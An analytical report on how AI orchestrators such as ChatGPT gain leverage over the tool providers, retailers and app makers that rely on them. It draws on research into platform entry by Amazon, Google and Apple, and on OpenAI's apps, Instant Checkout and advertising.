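Suppose four in ten users ask for help with an email to the supplier after they receive a contract review. The orchestrator's owner can add that feature, while the firm that reviews the contracts may never learn that anyone wanted it. If most requests concern short, standard agreements, the owner could also handle those with its own model and send the firm only the long, difficult ones, which cost more to review.

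Hydari and Muzaffar propose that an orchestrator becomes more able to take value from a tool provider as it observes a larger share of users' goals, past requests and feedback, and the provider observes a smaller share. The orchestrator can do this by ranking the provider lower, replacing it or absorbing its function. They expect this ability to be weaker where the provider deals directly with users and can see what they wanted, what else they considered and whether they were satisfied.

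Most large business customers have some protection against AI providers training on their data. The *ChatGPT Enterprise AI Communication Toolkit*, OpenAI's training material for companies, states that OpenAI doesn't use ChatGPT Enterprise data to train its model. Hydari and Muzaffar report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer business terms that exclude training by default. The gaps are in consumer accounts, in small companies that use those accounts for work, and among employees who use AI without their employer's knowledge.

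A ban on training also leaves a company free to learn in other ways. Without training a model on anyone's contracts, it can track how often its agent calls contract-review tools, where those calls fail and which results users revise, and then decide what to build. Hydari and Muzaffar add that outsiders would struggle to distinguish this kind of observation from forbidden learning.

A provider would find it just as hard to prove that an orchestrator had used intent data to copy it. The orchestrator's product team could have got the same idea from the provider's public website or from talking to customers. Researchers could test the proposition by comparing similar providers that get the same share of their business from one orchestrator but differ in how much they see of their users, for instance because only some require a login. If the orchestrator replaced both groups equally often, that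 would be evidence against the proposition.

### Changing or ending access

The company that runs a developer programme can also close it. Hydari and Muzaffar cite Wolfram, whose plugin OpenAI featured in 2023 before ending all ChatGPT plugins. A provider will normally hear about such a closure but may be unable to prevent it. Because a closure affects every developer in the programme, it is poor evidence that the company was targeting any one of them.

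A negotiated contract can limit the damage. Hydari and Muzaffar advise firms to ask for minimum terms, notice before the orchestrator withdraws a technical interface, rules for crediting sales, a right to audit, and help with moving when the contract ends. A firm that has only accepted the standard developer terms is unlikely to have most of these.

Coding tools can depend on an AI company in another way, because many of them buy the model itself. Anthropic sells access to Claude to companies whose coding agents compete with its own Claude Code. It could make its competitors' products worse by giving them slower service, less capacity or fewer features. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models when this would pay. Poor service to rivals wins customers for the company's own app, but it also costs the company access fees when rivals leave. The difference between the quality of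 service its own app gets, *Q*, and the quality rivals get, *q*, is

*Q* − *q* = {α*mS*[(1 − *S*) + *s*] − *pρη*/*q*} / γ.

Here α is the share of an app's quality that depends on the model, *m* is the company's profit per customer, and *S* and *s* are the market shares of its own app and of each rival. A rival buys access at price *p* with probability *ρ*, *η* measures how strongly *ρ* responds to quality, and γ reflects the cost of providing good service.

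With the invented values α = 0.5, *m* = 1.67, *S* = 0.4, *s* = 0.2, *p* = 0.1, *ρ* = 0.8, *η* = 1 and γ = 0.33, the company's own app gets a quality of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its rivals get 0.4. If *η* doubles, so that rivals are twice as sensitive to poor service, and the other values stay the same, rivals also get 0.6.

Part of a gap in quality comes from the company's reasons for serving its own customers well, so a gap wouldn't prove that the company was trying to hurt its rivals. In this example, a company that gained nothing from its rivals' losses would still give them a quality of only about 0.49.

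Besanson judged in April 2026 that Anthropic had little incentive to discriminate in consumer products but more in coding agents, and that conditions at Google and OpenAI favoured discrimination most. These comparisons rest on stylised assumptions and don't establish that any of the companies has degraded a competitor's service. Besanson's model also assumes only one supplier. Besanson notes that software such as LiteLLM helps developers switch between several companies' AI models, which weakens the incentive to discriminate.

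In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 but openly restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. Besanson treats this kind of restriction as a separate danger, because a competitor outside the group can't get the stronger model by paying more. Competition between ordinary models wouldn't remove that disadvantage. But companies also restrict powerful models for safety reasons, so the restriction doesn't show that Anthropic was targeting rival coding tools.

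The coding agent Pi, which poses as Claude Code, is another unclear case. Blocking it would give Claude Code an advantage, but Anthropic could reasonably object to one program passing itself off as another. It would be more telling if competitors that pay the normal price and follow the rules got worse service while other customers on the same terms saw no change.

### What restrains an orchestrator

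An orchestrator needs good tools, and even a large company can't build them all. OpenAI's always-on agents can use more than 4,000 apps, according to 張. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) presents ChatGPT as an open ecosystem where developers can reach its users directly. If OpenAI copied its partners too often, developers might stop bringing it their best work.

This protects tool providers as a group better than it protects any one of them, because the orchestrator can mistreat one contract reviewer and still call the others. A small market can also protect a provider. Almost every office worker needs documents and slides, so OpenAI can spread the cost of building those apps over a huge number of users. A tool that checks shipping contracts under Norwegian law has far fewer potential users, so the orchestrator may prefer to leave it to a specialist. That protection will weaken if AI makes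 specialist software much cheaper to build.

Competition between AI companies gives more protection to a firm that needs a model than to one that needs access to their users. A coding tool that supports several models can move its work from Claude to Gemini if Anthropic's service gets worse. A contract-review tool that becomes available through Gemini still can't reach customers who use only ChatGPT.

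## What earlier platforms did to the firms that relied on them

Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook have long had the kind of power over sellers, developers and websites that an orchestrator's owner has over the contract-review firm. They have copied products, changed what users see first and rewritten their terms. Researchers have measured some of the consequences, which vary a lot. Sellers scaled back after Amazon began selling their products, while makers of photo apps released more updates after Google launched its own photo app.

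### Amazon's entry into its sellers' products

Amazon runs a marketplace for outside sellers and also sells products itself. Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, recorded 163,853 products that only outside sellers offered in June 2013. Ten months later, Amazon had started selling 4,852 of them, or 3%.

Amazon was more likely to start selling a product itself if the product already sold well, had a high price and had good reviews. A product rated above four stars had 25% higher odds of entry than one with no rating. Amazon was less likely to enter if a product took a lot of work to sell. Zhu and Liu measured that work by counting the customer questions that sellers answered on the product's page, and each extra answer per month lowered the odds of entry by about 10%.

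They think Intel behaved differently partly because the companies that built devices around its processors had to invest heavily in designs that worked with its technology. Earlier field research had found that Intel tried not to compete with those companies. Most Amazon sellers invest little that is specific to Amazon, so Amazon loses less by discouraging them.

Zhu and Liu estimated the effects of Amazon's entry by pairing each product that Amazon had started selling itself with a similar one that it had not. Entry improved a product's sales rank by 57%, enough to move it from 1,000th place to 430th. Prices stayed about the same, but buyers saved an average of $1.84 on delivery, assuming they qualified for Amazon's free shipping. The original seller didn't necessarily benefit from the extra sales, because Amazon was now selling the product too. Sellers were six percentage points more likely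 to stop offering a product if Amazon had entered, although more than 40% stopped in both groups. Affected sellers also cut the number of products they listed on Amazon by 24.1% compared with unaffected sellers.

Zhu and Liu observed the sellers only twice and only on Amazon, so they couldn't distinguish a seller that shrank from one that moved to eBay. Amazon may also have chosen products for reasons they couldn't see. They calculated that a hidden factor could explain away some of their results only if it changed the odds of Amazon's entry by at least 30%. That isn't much more than the 25% associated with a good rating, but the hidden factor would also have to predict extremely well what happened to the product afterwards.

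### Android developers before and after Google's entry

Developers may react to a platform before it enters their market. Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, studied this by treating Apple's entry into a market as a warning to Android developers there that Google might follow. They identified 31 cases between 2007 and 2015 in which Apple began competing with iPhone developers. Google entered the same market in 84% of them, usually after Apple.

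Wen and Zhu examined flashlight apps, podcast players and tools like Apple's Guided Access, which locks a device to a single app. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. Developers facing the threat of Google's entry reduced innovation on the affected apps, measured by updates, by 5.1% and raised prices by 1.8%. They also released 4% more updates to their other apps and 3% to 10% more new apps. An earlier version, *How Do Complementors Respond to the Threat of Platform Owner Entry?* (Wen and Zhu, 2016), found that developers cut back further on the affected apps once Google entered.

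Developers with popular apps instead increased innovation, by 7.8% on the threatened apps and by 15% on their other apps. Wen and Zhu had predicted this, because a developer with many users might be able to compete with Google or persuade Google to buy it. They also point out that less work on the threatened apps may be no great loss to society, since many apps, such as flashlights, already had similar features. That redundancy makes flashlight apps a poor guide to what would happen to a complicated product like contract review.

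Google's launch of Google Photos in May 2015 produced a different result. Foerderer, Kude and colleagues (2016), in *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, compared 1,266 photography apps with 5,700 entertainment apps for three months before and after the launch. Google had not announced Photos in advance, so developers had little chance to react early. The researchers identified major updates by searching release notes for words such as "new" and "feature". After the launch, the monthly probability of a major update rose by 9.6 percentage points more for photography apps than for entertainment apps, a large increase given that the average across the whole sample was about 2% a month.

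Foerderer and colleagues considered two explanations. One was that developers were racing to keep up with Google, but the apps whose ratings fell did not release more updates, as they should have if this were true. The other was that Google Photos might have drawn attention to photography apps in general. Photography apps did receive more reviews after the launch, and accounting for this growth reduced the estimated post-launch effect of Google's entry from 7.1 to 4.5 percentage points. The published version of *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* adds that this effect was stronger for larger and more diversified developers.

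However, updates can bring in reviews, because people often comment on new features, so extra attention may explain less of the increase than it seems to. The count of major updates is also puzzling. According to a footnote in the working paper, developers release about one every two months, far more often than 2% a month. More importantly, neither version measured developers' profits, so a developer that worked twice as hard and still lost half its customers would count as more innovative.

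Other research on the same platforms is inconclusive. *Effects of platforms' entry into own marketplace* (Jamison, Tęcza and Wang, 2023) found that Apple's new apps encouraged innovation by other developers, while Google's new apps on Android discouraged it.

### Twenty-three entries by Apple

Developers call it "sherlocking" when Apple copies their product. The name comes from Apple's search tool Sherlock, which took over the functions of an outside app called Watson. In *Sherlocking*, Leyden (2026) studied 23 cases between 2016 and 2021, far more than earlier studies covered. Apple released a separate app, such as Translate, in 14 of them and built the function into iOS in the other nine.

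Leyden used a language model to compare app descriptions and find the apps closest to each Apple product. He followed the resulting 2,034 iPhone apps, and a comparison group of 884 similar Android apps, for nine months before and after Apple's entry. The iPhone apps' prices rose by an average of $0.70 relative to those of the Android apps. Most of the increase came from free apps starting to charge, since apps that already charged barely changed their prices.

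The effects on price were much larger when Apple built the function into iOS:

| Effect on competing apps | Apple released a separate app | Apple built it into iOS |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | +$0.15 | +$1.17 |
| Share of apps that were free | −1.6 percentage points | −16.5 percentage points |
| Monthly growth in number of ratings | +1.3 percentage points | +1.2 percentage points |

Leyden's explanation is that people have to find and download a separate app, while a built-in function reaches every user and nobody can remove it. A free app that does the same thing has little to offer, so its developer must find customers who will pay for something more. The growth in ratings suggests that both kinds of entry by Apple also brought more attention to competing apps.

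The effects on individual apps varied widely around the averages. User ratings fell sharply for the apps most similar to Apple's product and improved for some of the less similar ones. Prices, however, rose most for moderately similar apps.

Leyden looked at seven outcomes in each market and found that Apple's entry had no statistically significant effect in 68% of cases. He concludes that a general ban on platforms entering their own markets would prevent a lot of harmless competition. This conclusion is stronger than his evidence. Some markets were tiny (the one for radio apps had three iPhone apps and four Android apps), so even a large effect could have gone undetected. His main comparison also covers only apps that stayed available for the full 18 months, which excludes any that were withdrawn because of Apple. A separate analysis found no significant change in how many apps left the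 store, but it would miss apps that developers abandoned and left in the store, which costs them almost nothing.

### How Google's flight box changed who got the clicks

In December 2011, Google began showing its own flight prices in a box on its search results page, above the unpaid links to travel sites. The box appeared for "cheap flights from sfo to san" but not for "cheaper flights from sfo to san", and Edelman and Lai used such differences between nearly identical searches to measure its effect on clicks. *Google's Exclusive Flight Search OneBox*, a summary of their early draft, reported that the box reduced the click rate on unpaid results by 65% and increased it on paid advertisements by 85%. The final version, *Design of Search Engine Services* (Edelman and Lai, 2016), found that paid clicks rose by more than half and unpaid clicks fell by about the same number.

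A travel site could therefore keep all its visitors and still be worse off. If it lost 1,000 free visits and replaced them through Google advertisements at 50 cents a visit, it would pay $500 for the same traffic. Edelman and Lai didn't measure whether travellers found better flights, so the box may have helped users while it hurt travel sites.

Chiou (2016), in *Vertical Integration and Antitrust in Search Markets*, compared clicks on Google with clicks on Yahoo and Bing over the same months. She found that Google's flight results took clicks from travel agencies, but that clicks on other review sites rose when Google added restaurant ratings from Zagat, a review company it had bought. Chiou suggests that users who see a flight price have their answer and less reason to visit another travel site, while users who see a restaurant rating may want to read more reviews.

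In March 2024, Google removed the flight box in the European Union to comply with the Digital Markets Act, which bars the largest platforms from favouring their own services in rankings. It added one section of links to airlines and another to flight comparison sites. *Who benefits from Google's SERP?* (Calzada, Duch-Brown and colleagues, 2026) compared traffic in France, Germany, Italy and Spain with traffic in the United Kingdom and the United States, where the box remained. Unpaid search traffic to low-cost airlines rose by 14% to 28% on computers and by 8% to 22% on phones. Smaller comparison sites gained up to 28.9%, but large ones such as Skyscanner and Booking.com had no significant gain.

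Google made more than 20 changes to its results page in the EU, so it is hard to separate the effect of removing the box from that of adding the new links. The gains were also in visits, which don't necessarily lead to bookings. Still, the results suggest that a prominent place on the page is worth most to firms that users wouldn't otherwise think of.

Users may return to the platform's own product. Calzada and colleagues describe research by Pape and Rossi (2025), which found that after Google removed clickable maps from its EU search results, searches for "maps" and "Google Maps" rose by 21% and visits to Google Maps from search rose by about 40%. Apple Maps gained only a little, and Bing Maps had no measurable gain.

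According to Calzada and colleagues' review of the research, Farronato and co-authors (2023) found that Amazon ranked its own brands above comparable products. This advantage was 30% to 60% as large as the one a seller would get from a sponsored listing. Waldfogel (2024) found that Amazon's preference for its own products fell substantially after the Digital Markets Act took effect. Lee and Musolff (2025) found that Amazon also favoured its own offers when choosing the default seller for a product. They estimated that this could benefit shoppers in the short run, because many prefer to buy from Amazon when the price and delivery are the same, but it does not help the sellers that lose those sales.

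### Zynga and the terms of dependence

Zynga made Facebook games such as CityVille and Mafia Wars. Facebook took 30% of what players spent on virtual goods in the games, according to the trade publication Game Developer. Before selling shares to the public in 2012, Facebook had to disclose that Zynga had provided 12% of its 2011 revenue, or about $444 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook got 12% of its revenue from Zynga* (2012). Facebook warned investors that its results could suffer if Zynga moved its games to competing platforms.

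Zynga needed Facebook even more, because most of its revenue came from people who played there. But providing 12% of Facebook's revenue gave Zynga bargaining power that few developers had. Zynga resisted when Facebook introduced its own payment system, Facebook Credits, and the two companies reached an agreement in 2010. PocketGamer.biz's *Zynga slowly severing ties with Facebook to move on rival platforms* reported that Zynga was believed to have received a larger share of revenue than other developers in return for keeping its games on Facebook, though neither company had published the terms.

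Zynga lost its special treatment when it renegotiated with Facebook, and from March 2013 Facebook's standard terms applied to it. In return, Zynga could offer games on other social platforms and no longer had to use Facebook Credits or show Facebook's ads on its own game pages. The new agreement also left Facebook free to make its own games, according to ETCentric's *Social Gaming*. Zynga's shares fell 12% in after-hours trading.

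That drop was small compared with the 74% that Zynga's shares had already lost since it went public in December 2011, so the new terms can't be the main reason for its decline. People were also moving from Facebook games to phone games. Zynga eventually rebuilt its business around phone games, but this meant depending on app stores instead. Zhu and Liu note that Apple also charged 30% on app sales and in-app purchases.

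Platforms can charge more where sellers have fewer alternatives. Zhu and Liu report that Amazon took 6% of the price of a computer but 45% of the price of an accessory for its Kindle e-reader, which sellers particularly wanted to sell on Amazon. They add that Amazon usually sets one rate for a whole category, so raising the fee to take more profit from one successful product would also affect the others. Amazon can instead sell that product itself without changing the fee.

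A platform can also cut off a firm's access. *Friends or foes?*, a survey of research on platform entry, gives the example of Meerkat, an app for broadcasting live video to Twitter followers. Meerkat relied on Twitter's data about who followed whom. Twitter bought a competing app, Periscope, and ended Meerkat's access to that data. Meerkat then disappeared.

Donato Cutolo and Martin Kenney (2021) call businesses in this position "platform-dependent entrepreneurs". They argue that the relationship is unequal because the business needs the platform much more than the platform needs any one business. The platform also writes the rules, can change them without the business's consent and sees more of what customers do. Amazon's sellers fit this description better than Zynga did, because Amazon can lose almost any one of them with little effect on its business. Zynga's importance to Facebook won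 it better terms for a few years, but didn't give it control over where people chose to play games.

### Why the results differ

The findings differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Zhu and Liu counted products, Foerderer and colleagues counted updates, and Edelman and Lai counted clicks. These measures could move in different directions after the same event. A developer might release more updates because it was losing customers, and a seller might list fewer products because it had found a better place to sell them. None of the researchers measured the affected firms' profits, which would matter most to a contract-review firm.

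The events also differed in how much new demand they created. Google Photos received wide press coverage and reached 100 million monthly users within five months. Some people who heard about it may have tried other photo apps too. By contrast, someone searching for a flight usually wants one ticket, so a flight box on the results page does little to increase demand.

Even when a platform brings in new demand, competing firms gain only if the platform leaves enough of it for them. If the platform's product takes a share *d* of the market, total demand must grow by *d*/(1 − *d*) for the other firms' combined sales to stay level. That is 25% for a product that takes 20% of the market and 400% for one that takes 80%. This is one reason similarity to the platform's product matters so much. An app that does exactly what Apple's new product does could lose most of its users, while one with a related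 function might gain some of the people newly interested in the subject.

Some firms can also shift their work to another product. The Android developers in Wen and Zhu's study did this quickly, and Google Photos brought the most attention to larger developers with several apps. A company with only one product can't spread its risk this way. But having many products didn't stop Amazon's affected sellers from pulling back. Once Amazon had started selling one of a seller's products, the seller may have expected it to start selling others.

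### How far the findings carry over to orchestrators

A contract reviewer built into ChatGPT would be more like an iOS function than a separate app, because users would have it without looking for it. Leyden's results therefore suggest that free contract-review tools would face the most pressure and that some would start charging for specialised work. The comparison is limited, though, because an iPhone user can still see and open a competing app even if Apple's version is built in, while a ChatGPT user may not know that other reviewers exist.

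This could weaken the main benefit that Foerderer and colleagues found. Google Photos helped other developers because people who became interested in photo apps could browse the alternatives. If OpenAI advertised contract review, the people it attracted would make their requests in ChatGPT, which could handle some itself instead of passing them to outside tools. Suppose outside tools had been receiving all 100,000 monthly requests, and the advertising doubled the total to 200,000. If ChatGPT handled half of them, outside tools would receive as many as before. If it handled 80%, they would receive 40,000.

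Some people would still browse ChatGPT's app directory or ask for the contract-review firm by name, and the firm, like a photo app, could benefit from the extra attention. The firm's size and reputation would probably matter more than they did on Android, because a user who never sees a list of tools can only ask for one she already knows.

Google's flight box is a closer precedent for how an orchestrator answers questions, but travel sites still had links below the box, and an orchestrator may show none. The loss of unpaid clicks that Edelman and Lai measured could therefore understate a firm's loss when an orchestrator handles a request itself. It could also overstate that loss, because checking a contract is harder than listing flight prices, and a user who doesn't trust the first answer may want a specialist's opinion. A quick built-in review would then work more like a Zagat rating and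 send people to the firm for a more thorough one.

An orchestrator can also take over part of a job, which Amazon couldn't do when it sold the same toaster as an outside seller. Suppose the contract-review firm performs 40,000 reviews a month at $2 each. ChatGPT then starts finding and comparing the clauses itself and pays the firm 60 cents a call just to check them against German law. The cheaper service attracts more users, and the firm's calls rise to 100,000 a month, but its sales fall from $80,000 to $60,000. A researcher who counted only calls would conclude that the firm had benefited, so the researcher would also need to know what the firm was paid for each call and what work it still did.

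Amazon's low rate of entry is probably a poor guide to how many tool providers will face competition from an orchestrator. Amazon had to find a supplier for each product it added, while a single update to an AI model can make it better at contract review, translation and bookkeeping at once. Answering customers' questions may also protect tool providers less than it protected Amazon's sellers, because an orchestrator can answer many of those questions itself.

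Removing an orchestrator's built-in tool might not restore the business other firms lost to it. Low-cost airlines gained visitors after Google removed its flight box, but people who had used Google Maps mostly kept using it. A built-in contract review tool that users already relied on could be more like Google Maps, especially if it stored their standard terms.

Researchers could adapt Wen and Zhu's method to test some of these predictions. Anthropic's release of a legal plugin in January 2026 gave contract-review firms on ChatGPT a reason to expect something similar from OpenAI. If these firms behaved like the Android developers, most would have spent less on contract review and more on other products, while the most popular would have invested more. Researchers could see part of this response in public release notes and prices, but they would need OpenAI's routing records to measure what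 happened to the firms' business.

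## How much business AI orchestrators have taken so far

Outsiders can't see OpenAI's routing records, so the best evidence of how much business an orchestrator brings comes from companies that have tried to sell through ChatGPT. Most that have spoken publicly sold very little inside the chat. ChatGPT also sends shoppers to retailers' own websites. That traffic is growing fast, but from what seems to be a low level.

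### Plugins and the GPT Store

OpenAI first let ChatGPT call other companies' services through plugins in 2023. Later that year it announced custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that a developer sets up for one purpose, and in 2024 it opened the GPT Store to distribute them. According to Axios' *OpenAI's push to make ChatGPT the new OS*, interest was strong at first, but the store became largely a way for companies to build apps for their own staff. Developers had no clear way to make money from the store, even if they attracted thousands of users.

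OpenAI dropped the plugins. When it presented its new apps in October 2025, the software developer Simon Willison wrote in his live notes that the company didn't mention plugins, its original experiment. A firm that had built a plugin in 2023 had to redo much of the work to offer a GPT, and then again to offer an app.

### Three hundred apps that were hard to find

The new apps started with seven partners, including Booking.com, Expedia and Spotify. OpenAI offered access to more than 800 million users and promised to explain later how developers could earn money. Sam Altman told reporters he expected the company to try a lot of things over the following months.

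In December 2025, OpenAI began accepting apps from any developer. An app could send buyers to the developer's own site to pay for physical goods, but OpenAI was still exploring how to handle sales of digital goods. Under those terms, the contract-review firm could let its existing customers log in through ChatGPT but had no clear way to sell new subscriptions there.

By the end of March 2026, ChatGPT had more than 300 apps. Bloomberg interviewed some of the companies that made them, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026) describes a sluggish start. The apps were hard to find in ChatGPT, and their makers had limited what they could do. These problems could reinforce each other, because companies have little reason to improve apps that few people find, and people have little reason to look for apps with few features.

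App makers want better placement, so we can't tell from their complaints how many people would have used the apps if they had been easier to find. But the second complaint is about the partners' own choices, since some of them were holding back from an orchestrator they had agreed to join.

### Instant Checkout

Instant Checkout was OpenAI's attempt to earn money directly from other companies' sales. OpenAI built it with the payments company Stripe and launched it in September 2025, starting with Etsy sellers in the United States. Fortune (2025) reported that more than a million merchants on Shopify, which provides software for online shops, would soon follow. Shoppers could confirm the delivery details and pay without leaving ChatGPT. The merchant received the payment, delivered the goods, handled returns and paid OpenAI a fee, which Hospitality Net's *OpenAI’s Commerce Repositioning* puts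 at 4%.

Very few merchants joined ChatGPT's Instant Checkout. In March 2026, Shopify's president told an investor conference that only around a dozen merchants on its platform were selling through AI tools of any kind, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from 'Instant Checkout' ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Etsy had made millions of items available, but it told Modern Retail that it hadn't seen a large volume of sales (*What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout*, 2026).

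From November 2025, Walmart offered about 200,000 products through ChatGPT's Instant Checkout, according to Search Engine Land's *Walmart*. Daniel Danker, a Walmart executive vice-president, told WIRED that the conversion rate (the share of shoppers who go on to buy) was three times lower for products sold inside ChatGPT than for those that required a click through to Walmart's website. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026), a newsletter article, gives a conversion rate of less than 1% for ChatGPT's buy button, compared with an industry average of 3% to 4%.

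A gap that large in purchase rates matters far more to a retailer than OpenAI's fee. Suppose 1,000 people are interested in a $50 product on which the retailer makes $10. If 3% of them buy on its website, it earns $300. If 1% buy inside ChatGPT, it earns $100 and keeps $80 after paying OpenAI $20. Without the fee, it would still earn $200 less than on its website.

Walmart didn't randomly assign shoppers to one checkout or the other, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with where people paid. People who click through to a shop may already be keener to buy, and the products also differed between the two groups.

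OpenAI removed Instant Checkout on March 4, 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. Retail Insight Network reports that Danker called it "a very temporary moment in time" the same day. Later that month, OpenAI said the first version hadn't offered merchants enough flexibility. It said merchants would use their own checkouts while ChatGPT focused on helping people find products.

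### Why shoppers paid somewhere else

One explanation is that people use ChatGPT to decide what to buy but don't want to pay there. Modern Retail cites a report that OpenAI's own staff had noticed this. A March 2026 survey in *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*, by the research company Forrester, is consistent with this explanation. Among online adults in the US, Britain and Canada who regularly used AI assistants, researching a product was one of the two most common uses reported, and completing a purchase was the least common. But few merchants offered checkout in an assistant at the time, so people had little chance to buy that way.

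The design also deterred customers. Instant Checkout handled one item at a time, and Danker said that customers feared receiving five boxes when they wanted one. They might also have had other items waiting in their Walmart cart. An executive at another large retailer told Modern Retail in October 2025 that the system would need coupons, live stock levels, loyalty schemes and store pick-up before it was ready, but it never got them.

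A better design could fix most of those faults, but retailers still wouldn't want to give up their customers. Marshal Cohen, a retail adviser at the research company Circana, said a retailer wants the chance to show people its other products. In his view, a shop that only fills orders from ChatGPT becomes a supplier of commodities. A contract reviewer has the same fear about going headless. This fear gave retailers a reason to welcome the end of Instant Checkout, even if the service could have sold more.

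The apps that replaced it leave retailers with more control. Walmart's app in ChatGPT links to the customer's Walmart account, takes payment through Walmart and includes its shopping assistant, Sparky. Shopify decided against a checkout app, so people who find its merchants' products in ChatGPT pay in the merchants' shops. In mid-March, Shopifreaks found only one company, Instacart, whose ChatGPT app supported direct checkout. By the end of the month, Modern Retail reported that Instacart's app also sent people to its website to pay.

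The retreat may not be permanent. Sephora, the cosmetics chain, planned to add checkout to its ChatGPT app later, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026).

### How many customers ChatGPT sends

ChatGPT could gain power over a retailer without taking the payment. Google's flight box hurt travel sites by changing who got the clicks, even though travellers still bought their tickets from airlines and agencies. If ChatGPT came to determine which shop most people visited, retailers would depend on it even if every sale took place on their own websites.

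Retailers that have described their results so far report growth more often than volume. Hospitality Net says visits to retail sites from AI services rose by 693% in a year, to almost eight times their previous level. That could still be a small share of visits. If AI services had supplied one visit in every thousand and total traffic stayed the same, they would now supply about eight. Instacart told Modern Retail that only a very small percentage of its orders came directly through AI agents. Etsy found ChatGPT more useful for sending people to its site than for selling to them. Expedia reported fast-growing traffic from AI search and high conversion rates, but not the share of its bookings that came from AI search.

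These counts leave out some of ChatGPT's influence. A person who asks it for a good tent and then types a shop's address into a browser looks like a direct customer. The counts can also overstate its influence, because some people who arrive through ChatGPT would have come anyway. A retailer could judge that influence better by asking new customers how they chose the shop.

OpenAI has kept adding features to ChatGPT that help people choose products. In March 2026 it introduced side-by-side comparisons of prices and reviews, and seven large retailers, including Target, Best Buy and Wayfair, were taking part through the system OpenAI had built with Stripe, according to The Keyword. In October it let people see how clothes would look on them and save products for later, according to OpenAI's *Napomene o izdanju* (2026), the Croatian edition of its release notes. Saved products give people another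 reason to start their next search in ChatGPT.

### Making apps easier to find

In September 2026 OpenAI addressed some of app makers' complaints. It announced plugin extensions that give an app its own place in ChatGPT's sidebar and a panel where people can work while they chat. It was also changing how it ranks and recommends apps, both in the directory and in conversations (杨, 2026, *OpenAI ChatGPT 插件扩展升级*). Users still choose which apps to connect and approve each one's access to their data.

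Better app recommendations would help little-known firms, but would also make OpenAI's ranking more important to them. In December 2025, OpenAI was experimenting with suggesting apps based on the conversation, the user's preferences and patterns of app use. If those patterns include how often other people use an app, a new contract-review app would start at a disadvantage to an established one.

According to 張, OpenAI Marketplace opened at the same time, and its first partners included Adobe, Salesforce and Harvey, which sells AI for legal work. Customers can pay there out of their existing spending commitments, which gives Harvey an advantage over a rival contract reviewer outside the marketplace. A law firm with money left in its commitment may feel that it is getting Harvey for nothing.

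It is too early to say how much business either programme will bring. OpenAI's September figures count its users, most of whom may never open another company's app. ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's products for longer jobs, had a little over 35 million weekly users between them, about 3% of ChatGPT's total. The number of available apps has grown from about 300 in March to the more than 4,000 that Dots can use, although the two counts may not cover the same kinds of connection.

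張 reports that OpenAI expected its partnership with Apple, which gave it a place in Apple's product, to bring in billions of dollars a year from subscriptions. When that didn't happen, OpenAI asked an outside law firm to consider its options.

### What OpenAI charges now

OpenAI has had more success with advertising than with commissions. It started showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and in less than 200 days they were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). To earn that much from a 4% fee, OpenAI would have needed $25 billion of purchases a year through ChatGPT. Ads can also earn money from people who only compare products, which is what most shoppers seemed to want from ChatGPT.

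On October 21, OpenAI extended ads to 26 more countries, making 89 in all, and said that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* compares this with 20,000 in late August. Some of that increase may come from how OpenAI counts, because the October figure includes everyone who has advertised since the launch.

The ads appear only on ChatGPT's free plan and its low-cost Go plan, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场，覆盖国家增至89个* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. A contract-review firm could use them to reach a shop owner with a free account, but not a lawyer whose employer pays for ChatGPT Enterprise.

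In September OpenAI also began testing business-sponsored agents with some US advertisers. An ordinary ad leaves the user to decide whether to visit the advertiser. If a sponsored agent could take on part of the user's task, the business would be paying for something closer to having the task routed to it.

OpenAI announced no general commission or billing system for apps in September, and the October expansion concerned only ads. This is cheap for developers, but they don't know what they will pay once they have built an app and found users. The contract-review firm can't work out whether a $100,000 integration will pay for itself without knowing whether OpenAI will eventually take 4% of its sales or 30%.

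### Google, Alibaba, Anthropic and Microsoft

Google's Gemini app had 750 million monthly users at the end of 2025, while ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to Forrester. The gap in weekly users was probably wider than these figures suggest, because a monthly count includes people who came only once that month. Walmart planned to offer Sparky in Gemini a month after bringing it to ChatGPT, so customers could reach the same Walmart account through either.

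Unlike OpenAI, Alibaba already runs some of China's largest shopping sites, and users of its assistant, Qwen, can pay through Alipay, its affiliate's payment service. Alibaba therefore needs far fewer agreements with outsiders to complete a purchase in the chat. Qwen had a reported 300 million monthly users at the end of 2025, but Forrester's figures don't show how much people buy through it. Even large sales might not mean that merchants had become more dependent on Alibaba, since many already relied on it for customers.

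Anthropic and Microsoft matter more than OpenAI to firms that sell to businesses. Battelle (2025), in *Target Has an OpenAI App. Is That Good News?*, judged OpenAI far behind both in that market, though this was before OpenAI opened its marketplace. Anthropic shares no revenue with Thomson Reuters. Microsoft's Azure marketplace charges a fee, but not for routing, because the buyer picks the agent.

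### Which sectors depend on an orchestrator

Large retailers don't yet depend on an orchestrator in the sense defined at the start, which requires a high share of business through it and few customers who would follow the firm elsewhere. Instacart gets few of its orders from AI agents, and people who want to shop at Walmart know how to reach it directly. Retailers are joining orchestrators mainly because they don't want to be late. Battelle notes that many of them were slow to adapt to search, and an executive at the home-improvement chain Lowe's told Modern Retail that he wasn't looking for an immediate rise in sales.

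Travel agencies may be more exposed. Much of their service is comparing flights and hotels, which an assistant can do itself, and Google's flight box has already taken clicks from them. Expedia says that travellers want to book with a brand they trust and have someone to call if a trip goes wrong, though it has an interest in investors believing this. If it is right, that preference protects its bookings more than its role in planning trips.

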